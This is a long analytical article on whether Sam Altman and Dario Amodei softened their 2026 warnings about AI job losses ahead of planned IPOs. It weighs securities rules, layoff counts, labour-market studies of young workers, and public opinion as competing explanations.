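Neither company had announced an IPO when Altman spoke. OpenAI's plans were public only through news reports that relied on unnamed people. A single source had told Shetti and Biswas that the company would file confidentially within weeks and hoped to list as early as September. Investors had last valued it at $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) gave Friday 22 May as the earliest date for the confidential filing but described the timing as uncertain. OpenAI would say only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options". Reuters had reported the $1 trillion valuation as a possible aim the previous October.

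Anthropic's plans were vaguer. In late March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) described early discussions with banks and named JPMorgan among those likely to compete for leading roles in both companies' offerings. Anthropic's offering may therefore have been another reason for Jamie Dimon's mildness on 5 May.

Fortune was right that both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft filing on 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. A week later OpenAI said it had done the same, but warned that a listing "may be a while" (Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026)).

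But the IPO plans predated May, which weakens the explanation that the two men softened their warnings because their companies were about to go public. Reuters had reported in 2025 that OpenAI was considering filing in the second half of 2026. In March 2026, Altman predicted a "painful adjustment" at a summit held by BlackRock, which manages money for the kind of institution that buys shares in large IPOs. If the prospect of selling shares made him careful about jobs, he should have been careful there. One could reasonably reply that the pressure grows as the date approaches, and that bankers were drafting the prospectus by late May, but then the explanation covers only the last few months before a sale.

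### Fortune's explanations of 5 May

Three weeks before Rogelberg's article, Fortune had explained Amodei's new tone without mentioning an IPO, although Bloomberg's report was already more than five weeks old. Lichtenberg suggested that new evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or that Amodei might have found that talk of a bloodbath was losing him public and political goodwill. Optimism would then have been more useful, particularly while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit involving the Pentagon and facing a difficult regulatory environment.

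He had no direct evidence for either, but he presented both as guesses and left readers to choose. His suggestion about political cost is more specific to Anthropic than the IPO explanation, because a company in a legal dispute with one part of the government has an obvious reason not to alarm the rest of it. But Amodei had published his long, gloomy essay only in January, and on 5 May he was still asking governments to prepare for the pessimistic case.

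Altman's remarks probably made the IPO more attractive as an explanation. A lawsuit against the Pentagon can't explain why the head of a rival company also sounded cheerful. Both companies were planning to sell shares, though, and one cause for two similar events is simpler than two separate causes. But the companies also faced the same public and the same labour market, so the share sales are not the only shared circumstance that could explain the similar tone.

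It is also doubtful that the two companies were moving together. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), published the day after Rogelberg's article, described them as "splitting into warring camps". Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had just told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". He said this within about a week of Anthropic's confidential submission, and it would have undercut any effort by the company to calm investors about jobs.

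### How the claim hardened

The AI news site The Decoder credited Fortune and condensed its article into a few paragraphs, titled *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. It opened by saying that the change had come "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". That phrase suggests a purpose more strongly than Fortune's "as" did, because people usually do something "just in time" for an event they have been preparing for. It also suggests a deadline, though neither company had a date for its IPO. The Decoder also left out Fortune's "reportedly" and "estimated", and so stated the trillion-dollar valuations as fact.

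The Decoder's summary left out better evidence for a financial motive that the site had already published. Its earlier article *OpenAI could file confidential IPO paperwork within days* noted that OpenAI had recently missed internal targets for revenue and users. A company behind its targets has more reason to reassure investors than one ahead of them.

Both articles also got Amodei's forecast wrong. He had warned about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, as Lichtenberg correctly reported on 5 May. Rogelberg wrote "50% of white-collar jobs", and The Decoder made the error explicit by writing "half of all white-collar jobs". If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, for example, Amodei's forecast covered a tenth of white-collar jobs, not half. In June The Wall Street Journal (2026) omitted "white-collar" instead and wrote "half of entry-level jobs", which would include jobs in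 shops and warehouses.

The mistake affects the argument about motive. If Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all office jobs and then talked about jobs expanding, that would have been a major retreat, and readers would naturally look for a hidden reason. His actual forecast is easier to reconcile with his later remarks, because firms could employ more people overall while hiring fewer beginners.

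Other outlets soon stated the link more firmly. In *Altman and Amodei Walked Back the AI Jobs Apocalypse*, published on a small AI news site on 27 May, Chen wrote that he had reread Fortune's article "with the calendar open in another tab" and that the IPO calendar, which he called the "subtext", explained it. He also stated that OpenAI had filed its S-1 four days before Fortune's article, though Bloomberg had given that date only as the earliest possible one. HR Tech Feed's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs walk back AI job warnings as IPOs loom*, an automated repost of a trade article, said the men reversed themselves "just as" their companies prepared to list.

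Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* went furthest, with the subheading "IPO valuations drive messaging". It attributes this claim to unnamed "market analysts" and "financial analysts", and its quotations from Altman, Amodei and Solomon all appear in Fortune's article. Its last paragraph nevertheless treats the motive as an open question. By July, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) ("Altman admits a mistake, Amodei changes his tune"), written by Tencent's technology news desk, stated as fact that a company rushing towards an IPO needs a good story, though it also listed other pressures, including public hostility and the lack of an apocalypse in the jobs data.

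These articles mostly repeated one suggestion from Fortune and added no evidence about motive, so how many there are should not make anyone more confident in the suggestion.

Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), published on 30 June, was more careful. It said that the softer talk came just before the expected IPOs and during a surge in public dislike of AI, and it advised readers to consider when executives make their predictions. It quoted the podcast host Steve Dowling, who said "It's part fundraising" and added that ego probably played a small part. But he was describing how AI executives speak to several audiences at once and offered no inside knowledge of Altman's or Amodei's reasons. Axios also noted that Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and one of the optimists in its article, had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

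### How an IPO could change what a chief executive says

The IPO explanation may be true even if its supporters have argued for it badly. Business Chief suggests that pension funds and asset managers want predictable growth and stable regulation, and that a company people blame for mass unemployment may get neither. The article's example is antitrust scrutiny, but antitrust law is mainly about competition, so taxes are a better example. If politicians believed Amodei's warnings and adopted the token tax he had proposed, Anthropic's shareholders would pay for it.

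The same risk had not put off private investors, however. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, which Shetti and Biswas called probably the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history. Anthropic had become one of the world's most valuable private companies while its chief executive was predicting a bloodbath. An IPO brings in new kinds of buyers, and a pension fund could plausibly be more nervous than a venture capitalist about a product that threatens its own members' jobs, though nobody quoted a pension fund saying so.

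Securities law is a less likely reason for the cheerfulness. Under Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933, nobody may offer a company's shares to the public before the company has filed a registration statement, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. In its guide for investors, the SEC says that regulators and courts count as offers not only proposals to sell at a price but also communications that "might generate public interest in an issuer or its securities". Breaking the rules on offers is called gun-jumping. The restrictions continue in a different form after the filing, through the "quiet period", at least until SEC staff declare the registration statement effective.

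Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a law firm's blog, warns that even upbeat comments about how fast a company or its industry is growing can count as part of a selling effort. The concern is that excited investors will decide whether to buy before they can read the prospectus. So the rules mainly discourage optimism. A cautious lawyer would probably have told Altman to say less about the future of AI, rather than to describe it more optimistically.

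The rules have exemptions, so they probably had little effect on either man's remarks in May. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, Rule 169 lets a company keep advertising its products and releasing factual information about its business. The company must have released similar information before, in much the same way, and must intend it for people such as customers rather than for investors. Much of Anthropic's briefing for banks seems to qualify. A forecast about employment across the economy fits less easily, because it is not factual information about the company.

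Rule 163A is more useful for forecasts. It exempts statements a company makes more than 30 days before it files, if they do not refer to the share offering (*Code of Federal Regulations*). A confidential submission does not count as the filing, so the 30 days are counted back from the later public filing. Neither company filed publicly within 30 days of its chief executive's remarks, and no account of either event describes the speaker promoting a share sale. Altman and Amodei were therefore probably free to make gloomy or hopeful forecasts.

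By coincidence, SEC chairman Paul Atkins criticised these rules on the day Altman spoke in Sydney. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that he wanted to reform them. In the speech, published as *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, he called them a "spider web" and noted that the last major reform was more than 20 years old. He had only asked his staff for recommendations, so the old rules still applied, but companies might reasonably have expected him to enforce them gently.

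Atkins mentioned that Section 11 of the Securities Act holds a company to stricter standards for material misstatements or omissions in a registration statement, such as an S-1. Section 11 doesn't cover remarks on stage, but if a chief executive predicts 20% unemployment and a furious public and the S-1 does not mention the danger, shareholders who lose money could easily quote the prediction in a lawsuit. The company can avoid the mismatch by toning down the speeches or by putting the warning in the S-1. Only the first would produce what Fortune described, and it would be riskier if the chief executive still believed the warning, because Section 11 punishes companies for leaving out known dangers. The SEC made such lawsuits less threatening in September 2025, when it adopted a policy of letting companies go public with rules that require shareholders to take their claims to arbitration.

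### Fear as a sales pitch

Three months before Rogelberg's article, Fortune had published a commentary, *The billion-dollar justification*, that gave a similar motive for the opposite behaviour. In it, Stout (2026) argued that AI companies predict job losses because they need investors' money. Training and running large models is so expensive that the companies must promise enormous returns. Telling investors that a model helps people work 20% faster "is not going to cut it", he wrote, but claiming that it will wipe out half of entry-level jobs might. He also noted that the companies forecasting the end of software engineering were hiring thousands of engineers.

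Simple arithmetic shows why the argument is appealing. A tool that makes an analyst on $100,000 a year 20% more productive is worth about $20,000 a year to the employer, while one that replaces the analyst is worth up to $100,000. An investor who believes AI will replace workers can therefore imagine a market about five times as large.

Stout runs an AI company, webAI, and he recommends putting AI in the hands of individuals and organisations instead of "distant systems", which sounds like a pitch for his own business. His evidence is also no more direct than Fortune's in May, since he quotes no investor persuaded by a warning. But if warnings attract capital, a company approaching an IPO has a reason to repeat them. Anyone who attributes the softer tone to money has to explain why investors would like the warnings in February and dislike them in May.

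Amodei's May argument offers one possible answer, because it reassures workers without promising investors any less, and so would have suited an IPO speech. An analyst who becomes ten times as productive adds output that would have cost $900,000 a year in pay. If customers want that extra output, the AI is worth even more than if it replaced the analyst.

Altman's remarks in Sydney were much less useful for selling shares. He stressed people's attachment to human contact and the slow pace of adoption, and asked where the revenue was. Investors who had counted on OpenAI replacing office workers would have found little encouragement. The IPO explanation therefore fits Amodei's words better than Altman's, although Fortune published its article in response to Altman's.

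### What the IPO explanation predicts

The two men's remarks in May can't establish their motives, but their later statements could help test the IPO explanation. If they softened their warnings to help sell shares, they can be expected to avoid forecasting large job losses by a specific date until the sale is over, especially in the last weeks before it, when a frightening headline could do the most damage. A new warning from Amodei in those weeks would be strong evidence against the explanation. If evidence changed his mind, he should sound gloomier whenever the labour market looks worse, however close the sale is.

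The explanation also implies that if one company is going to list before the other, its chief executive should be the more reassuring of the two men, because he has more to lose by speaking freely. OpenAI said in June that its listing might be a while off, which makes this easier to check.

Silence about jobs around an IPO filing would not show that either man was hiding a gloomy view, because the gun-jumping rules give every company a reason to go quiet then. A calm tone about jobs after an IPO would also be hard to interpret, because a listed company still has a share price to protect. A paragraph about unemployment among the risks in an S-1 would reveal little, since careful lawyers would probably include one whatever the chief executive believes. It would be more informative if the S-1 described job losses as likely while the chief executive was telling audiences not to worry.

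## Coverage that set the remarks against layoffs

Fortune's article was about why Altman had changed his tone. Other outlets asked whether he was right, mostly by comparing his optimism with that month's layoffs. Whether he was right also matters to the dispute over his motive, because if his earlier forecast had failed, he would have an ordinary reason to drop it.

Reuters drew the contrast in one sentence that listed HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Altman's host, Commonwealth Bank, among the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs. It did not mention that Commonwealth Bank had already reversed one such announcement. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to cope. In August the bank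 apologised, conceded that it still needed the 45 jobs and offered to keep the staff.

TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong'* was blunter than Reuters, objecting that by many accounts the apocalypse Altman dismissed had already reached a number of industries. It cited Meta, which had laid off about 8,000 people days earlier, and Standard Chartered, which had cut thousands of jobs in favour of AI tools and whose chief executive had spoken of "lower value human capital". Benzinga's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Not Lead To A Global 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) also cited 5,000 job cuts at Salesforce and an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 at Oracle.

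The layoffs were large for these companies, but AI played a different role in each. Salesforce is the closest case to AI replacing workers, since it had deployed AI agents to deal with customers. Oracle was moving money into AI infrastructure. TechRadar wrote that Meta's layoffs followed several failed AI projects, while Benzinga linked them to an "AI-first" model for the company. Neither account describes AI doing the work of the 8,000 people Meta laid off.

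eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions* (2026) also mentioned companies that cited AI when cutting staff, but treated it as an open question whether the technology was replacing workers or changing how they worked. It read Altman's new view as a more cautious estimate of how fast the disruption would come.

TIME's reporter was more interested in whether AI was worth its price. Schneid (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, recalled Altman's earlier statement that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today", then turned to companies struggling with the cost of AI. Uber's chief technology officer had admitted using up the whole 2026 budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that computing cost his team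 far more than its employees did. Employers have little reason to replace people with something more expensive, so this supports Altman's account of AI's current effect on jobs. But a company that overspends on AI may also lay people off to pay for it, and some of the layoffs seemed to fit that pattern.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* sided with him: "The data, so far, agrees with him." It relied mainly on the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre that had found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations. It also pointed out that OpenAI had proposed taxes on automated labour and a national wealth fund earlier in the year, which would make little sense if the company expected no disruption. The article said Altman conceded that customer support would largely disappear. Reuters, its source for the event, did not report this, though Altman had said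 it on earlier occasions.

The most thorough comparison was *Is OpenAI's Altman right to be 'delighted'* (2026), an article from the news site Cryptopolitan that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. It accepted that national unemployment was stable, then cited Goldman Sachs research estimating that AI had reduced American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year. The effect came mostly from weaker hiring, particularly for junior roles. The article quoted Altman's remark about "a real risk" but left out his next words, "and it still may", which would have supported its argument.

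### What the layoff counts measure

The best-known running total of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. According to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise to 3-Month High* (2026), employers cited AI for 49,135 job cuts from January through April, and technology companies announced 85,411 cuts for all reasons. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) counts 300,749 announced cuts over the same period, so employers cited AI for about 16% of them.

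Later reports extend the count to the end of November. The May figures below come from CME Group (2026). The later totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in the November edition of the firm's *Challenger Report*. The later AI figures come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs jump sixteenfold in November as restructuring reaches non-tech companies"). The June to October row is what remains after subtracting the other months.

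| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts employers attributed to AI | AI's share | Cuts at technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% | 85,411 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June–October | 219,434 | 33,687 | 15% | 47,848 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 178,450 |

Altman spoke in May, which turned out to be the worst month of the year for job cuts attributed to AI. That helps explain why so many journalists thought of layoffs when they heard him. The monthly average then fell by more than four-fifths between June and October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the swing probably reflects when a few large companies announced cuts.

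The count records announcements without separating layoffs planned for the near future from later ones, so CME Group advises caution in reading it. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states. The company's plan, which will take about four years, therefore probably accounts for much of November's figure.

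The employer also gives the reason for the layoffs, which allows for the AI washing that Altman had complained of in February. Rogelberg's *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (2026) reported three weeks before the Sydney event that Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale lab, thought some companies were using AI to excuse poor results. "Because of AI" can also mean that the company needs the salary money for chips and software. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in the spring that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves, "the money for those roles is" going to it. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that his firm and the labour-data company Lightcast wanted any plan that cites AI to name the work AI would change. That would be a decent test, though most of the announcements in the spring coverage would have had trouble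 meeting it.

These faults mostly exaggerate the number of jobs AI has replaced. But the count also leaves out some of these jobs, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce.

Total announced cuts were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but this is poor evidence for Altman's remarks about AI because most of the decline came from government, retail and warehousing. Government cuts alone fell by 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794, which was more than half of the overall decline. Cuts at technology companies rose by 16%, and AI was cited more widely as a reason for cuts. Even if every technology cut in November was due to AI, two-thirds of that month's AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. "These are consumer products makers and insurers," Challenger said, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs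 highest in years, report says* (2026).

### Why the national figures barely move

Even if AI had caused all 142,393 cuts, they would hardly show in the national figures. They average about 13,000 a month, while the country has nearly 160 million jobs on company and government payrolls. Employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and many of them soon find other work. Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to about 190,000 a year, or 0.1% of the labour force, and Goldman put the effect on the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points. Thousands of layoffs at Meta in a week are therefore consistent with what Altman said about the economy as a whole.

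A bad month for overall employment is also weak evidence about whether AI is reducing jobs. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, but that unemployment fell to 4%.

The Yale study looks for a shift of workers out of the occupations AI threatens, which a national unemployment rate could hide. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rise from 10% to 12%, 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a co-author of the study explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most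 at risk.

The researchers' first report, in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs had changed much as it did when personal computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* adds that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had stayed largely steady, and that the unemployed were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

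In their update for March 2026, the latest available when Altman spoke, the researchers found no significant difference in how fast the occupational mix was changing or in how long people from exposed jobs stayed unemployed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in their 14 October analysis they still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

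Rogelberg also described a survey of thousands of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that supports the same conclusion. Nearly 90% said AI had made no difference to employment at their companies in the three years after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the announcements in the Challenger count, especially if some of the other executives work for very large employers.

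The Next Web was right about the economy as a whole. But the comparison with personal computers is only partly reassuring, since computers kept changing office work for decades after the 1980s. The occupational mix also doesn't measure workers' ages, so it would not change if firms recruited experienced people instead of beginners. Altman had said he was delighted to be wrong about *entry-level* jobs, and Yale's measure could easily miss a decline in those.

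### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about beginners comes from three Stanford economists. Rogelberg had cited their first results, from August 2025, in her article on AI washing. They published a major update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in August 2026.

They used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task was to language models. Then they compared employment in each group, by age, with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

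Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed groups kept pace, their employment would have been at 110% of its old level instead of 89%. The economists describe it as 19% below where it would have been, because 89 is 81% of 110. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The economists found that the 19% gap came from reduced hiring rather than from young people losing their jobs. Young workers in exposed occupations had become *less* likely to leave their jobs. The gap also doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs vanished from the economy. A graduate who can't find work in customer service and becomes a home health aide widens it twice, by lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

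By the simpler measure the economists now prefer, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 13% in the first version came from a regression that allowed for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with the new 19% is also misleading, because it makes the gap seem to have grown by half.

The gap amounts to roughly 0.9% of all employment in the sample, built up over more than three years. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall of 21 percentage points applies to 4.2% of all workers. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% over the same period. One group of beginners can therefore face a severe problem while the labour market as a whole remains stable,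 and the economists themselves report no sign of economy-wide displacement.

The paper's best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude users hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. Where people mostly handed tasks over, employment of the youngest workers had fallen by about 10% for each standard deviation (a statistical unit of spread) of automation, but there was no such decline where they mostly worked with Claude. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

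The economists acknowledge serious reasons for doubt, though, and call their results descriptive, not causal. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Whether they should make this adjustment is debatable, because the knowledge people learn at university may be what AI reproduces best. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

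The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey. The direction of the Stanford result seems fairly solid, but its size for the whole country is very uncertain.

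### The decline before ChatGPT

According to another study, which The Decoder mentioned but did not name, the troubles of coders, writers and other workers exposed to AI began before ChatGPT. The description fits 2026 work by Frank and colleagues, which the Stanford economists cite for the finding that exposed jobs were already deteriorating.

The Stanford data also show an early decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well at the start of the pandemic, when office workers could work from home but waiters could not. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and it then continued until relative employment was about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

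A study of exposed jobs that starts in 2020 or 2021 will therefore correctly find a decline that began well before ChatGPT. But if the whole decline were a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022, and it continued for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates were falling.

The two findings conflict less than The Decoder's summary suggests, since one concerns when the decline began and the other why it continued. The early losses are evidence against blaming AI for all the losses since 2022. According to the Stanford dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier losses. The 2024 timing is at least plausible for AI, because few employers could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within months of its release.

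### The evidence from late 2026

Several studies from the second half of 2026 examine unemployment directly, and not all of them agree with Yale. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed reached a similar conclusion about job searches but warned against overstating it. Less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, so something besides AI was also slowing hiring.

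In January the Dallas Fed had attributed the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as many students do when they graduate. Unemployment figures can entirely miss people who don't make that move.

Two September 2026 papers on recent graduates appear to conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in June, July and August, when the new class was looking for work, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reported that, for graduates of the degree courses most exposed to AI, initial employment fell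 by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, and only a minority of them have the most exposed degrees. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the harm appears in earnings but not in the unemployment rate or layoff counts.

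### Which of Altman's claims the evidence tests

None of these studies can test Altman's firmest statement, that there would be no jobs apocalypse, because it was about the future. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly decline to make predictions. Yale's results show that no apocalypse had begun by October 2026, but Amodei had never claimed that one had begun.

Studies of young workers bear more directly than layoff figures do on what Altman said about entry-level jobs. He had expected AI to eliminate more of them "by now" but never said how many, so even good data cannot show whether he was wrong. The 19% shortfall in one sample of firms would be better than he expected if he had meant half of those jobs, but worse if he had meant a tenth. Journalists who answered him with layoffs used the wrong figures, because AI seems to harm beginners mainly by keeping them from being hired.

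In 2025 Altman called customer service work "totally, totally gone", but the occupation has clearly survived. As of July 2026, the Stanford dashboard shows noticeable declines among customer service representatives up to the age of 30 but growth among older ones. His explanation that people care about dealing with other people can't be the whole reason the occupation survived, since a caller who wants a human would presumably accept a 24-year-old. The Stanford economists suggest that AI reproduces what people learn from books and manuals more easily than what they learn on the job. That would explain the age difference, but it is less encouraging than Altman's explanation, because beginners have had no chance to gain the experience that protects their older colleagues.

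The data also make it harder to argue that good news about entry-level work changed Altman's mind, because the position of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was getting worse in the year before he spoke. He may have been thinking of total employment, which held up over the same period, or comparing modest losses with a much gloomier private expectation.

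## Other explanations for the change of tone

Fortune's headline hinted that the IPOs explained why Altman and Amodei sounded more hopeful. Between late May and July 2026, other journalists and experts suggested more ordinary reasons, such as public dislike of AI or a labour market that had not collapsed. Axios at first doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had moved in the same direction.

### A hostile public

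Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, suggested the public-opinion explanation to TIME on the day Altman spoke. He said in Schneid's article that research had made it "pretty clear" that Americans felt negative about AI, and that the industry, "in particular Sam Altman", had responded with an about-face. He added that it was hard to say whether the companies had changed their forecasts or were "just trying to change the narrative".

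Polls taken before the speech support his description of the public. NBC News questioned 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, and found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Fortune (2026) reported that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse ratings. Later in March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

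In the same poll, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Their pessimism about everyone else's job may therefore have come more from what they had heard, much of it from AI executives, than from what they had seen at work. *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article from early July, quotes a similar explanation from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said in May that people were afraid of losing their jobs to AI because "all these smart people keep saying that". If he was right, more hopeful forecasts were an obvious way to reduce that fear.

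The timing is less convincing. Americans had long worried about AI and jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently" (Davis, 2025, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*). Fortune covered the NBC poll on 9 March, two days before Altman predicted a "painful adjustment" at the BlackRock summit. If bad polls made him more cautious, the change came more than two months later. The IPO explanation also has trouble explaining his March prediction.

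By late May, however, the hostility was harder to ignore. Students at the University of Arizona had booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he discussed AI at their graduation. On 23 May, three days before the Sydney event, people protested at Utah's state capitol against a huge proposed data centre.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take*, published in late May, described Altman's remarks as "crisis management" by a man who had become a target of public anger. It added sarcastically that there was no better time to correct yourself than after securing a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. That is a different financial motive from the one in Fortune's headline. On this view, the warnings had helped OpenAI raise money, and Altman could drop them once he had it. This would explain the change of tone, but OpenAI had not finished raising money, because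 its IPO was still to come.

In June, Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* argued that AI companies have reason to care about being disliked, because residents had been surprisingly successful at blocking the data centres that the companies need in order to grow. Unpopularity alone might not stop the companies, it argued, because American unions are weak. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, similarly told Bindley that data centres and possible regulation gave the new message "a political component".

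Data centres are unpopular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. When the pollsters offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include job losses, so the poll didn't measure how many opponents were worried about them. Reassurance about office work would not lower electricity costs, though it might make people less eager to fight AI companies in general.

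The best evidence for this explanation comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. In 2025 he said it was important to "really be straight up" about the groups of workers AI might displace. In 2026, according to Gizmodo, he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He said OpenAI needed to explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families. Lehane was openly treating the public's view of AI as a problem for the company to solve, though he was not describing Altman's private reasons.

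Gizmodo also relied on Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), which reported a poll in which 53% shared that fear. The six-day poll ended on 8 June, so it cannot have influenced Altman's remarks on 26 May. The poll also suggests that general unease had grown slowly, since 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in 2023.

The softer message did not noticeably improve opinion. In late July the news site Semafor reported a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found in August that young adults' concern was still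 rising. Because a public-relations effort can fail, these results are weak evidence of whether there had been one.

### Bad for business

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a simpler commercial reason to the Wall Street Journal. He said AI leaders "may have realized" that it was "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy". He gave no evidence that a company had lost sales.

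It is unclear which customers the warnings would have put off. A finance director may like software that reduces the wage bill, which is why Stout argued in February that predictions of job losses attract money. But the director's staff have to use the software, and they have little reason to help make it work if they think it will replace them.

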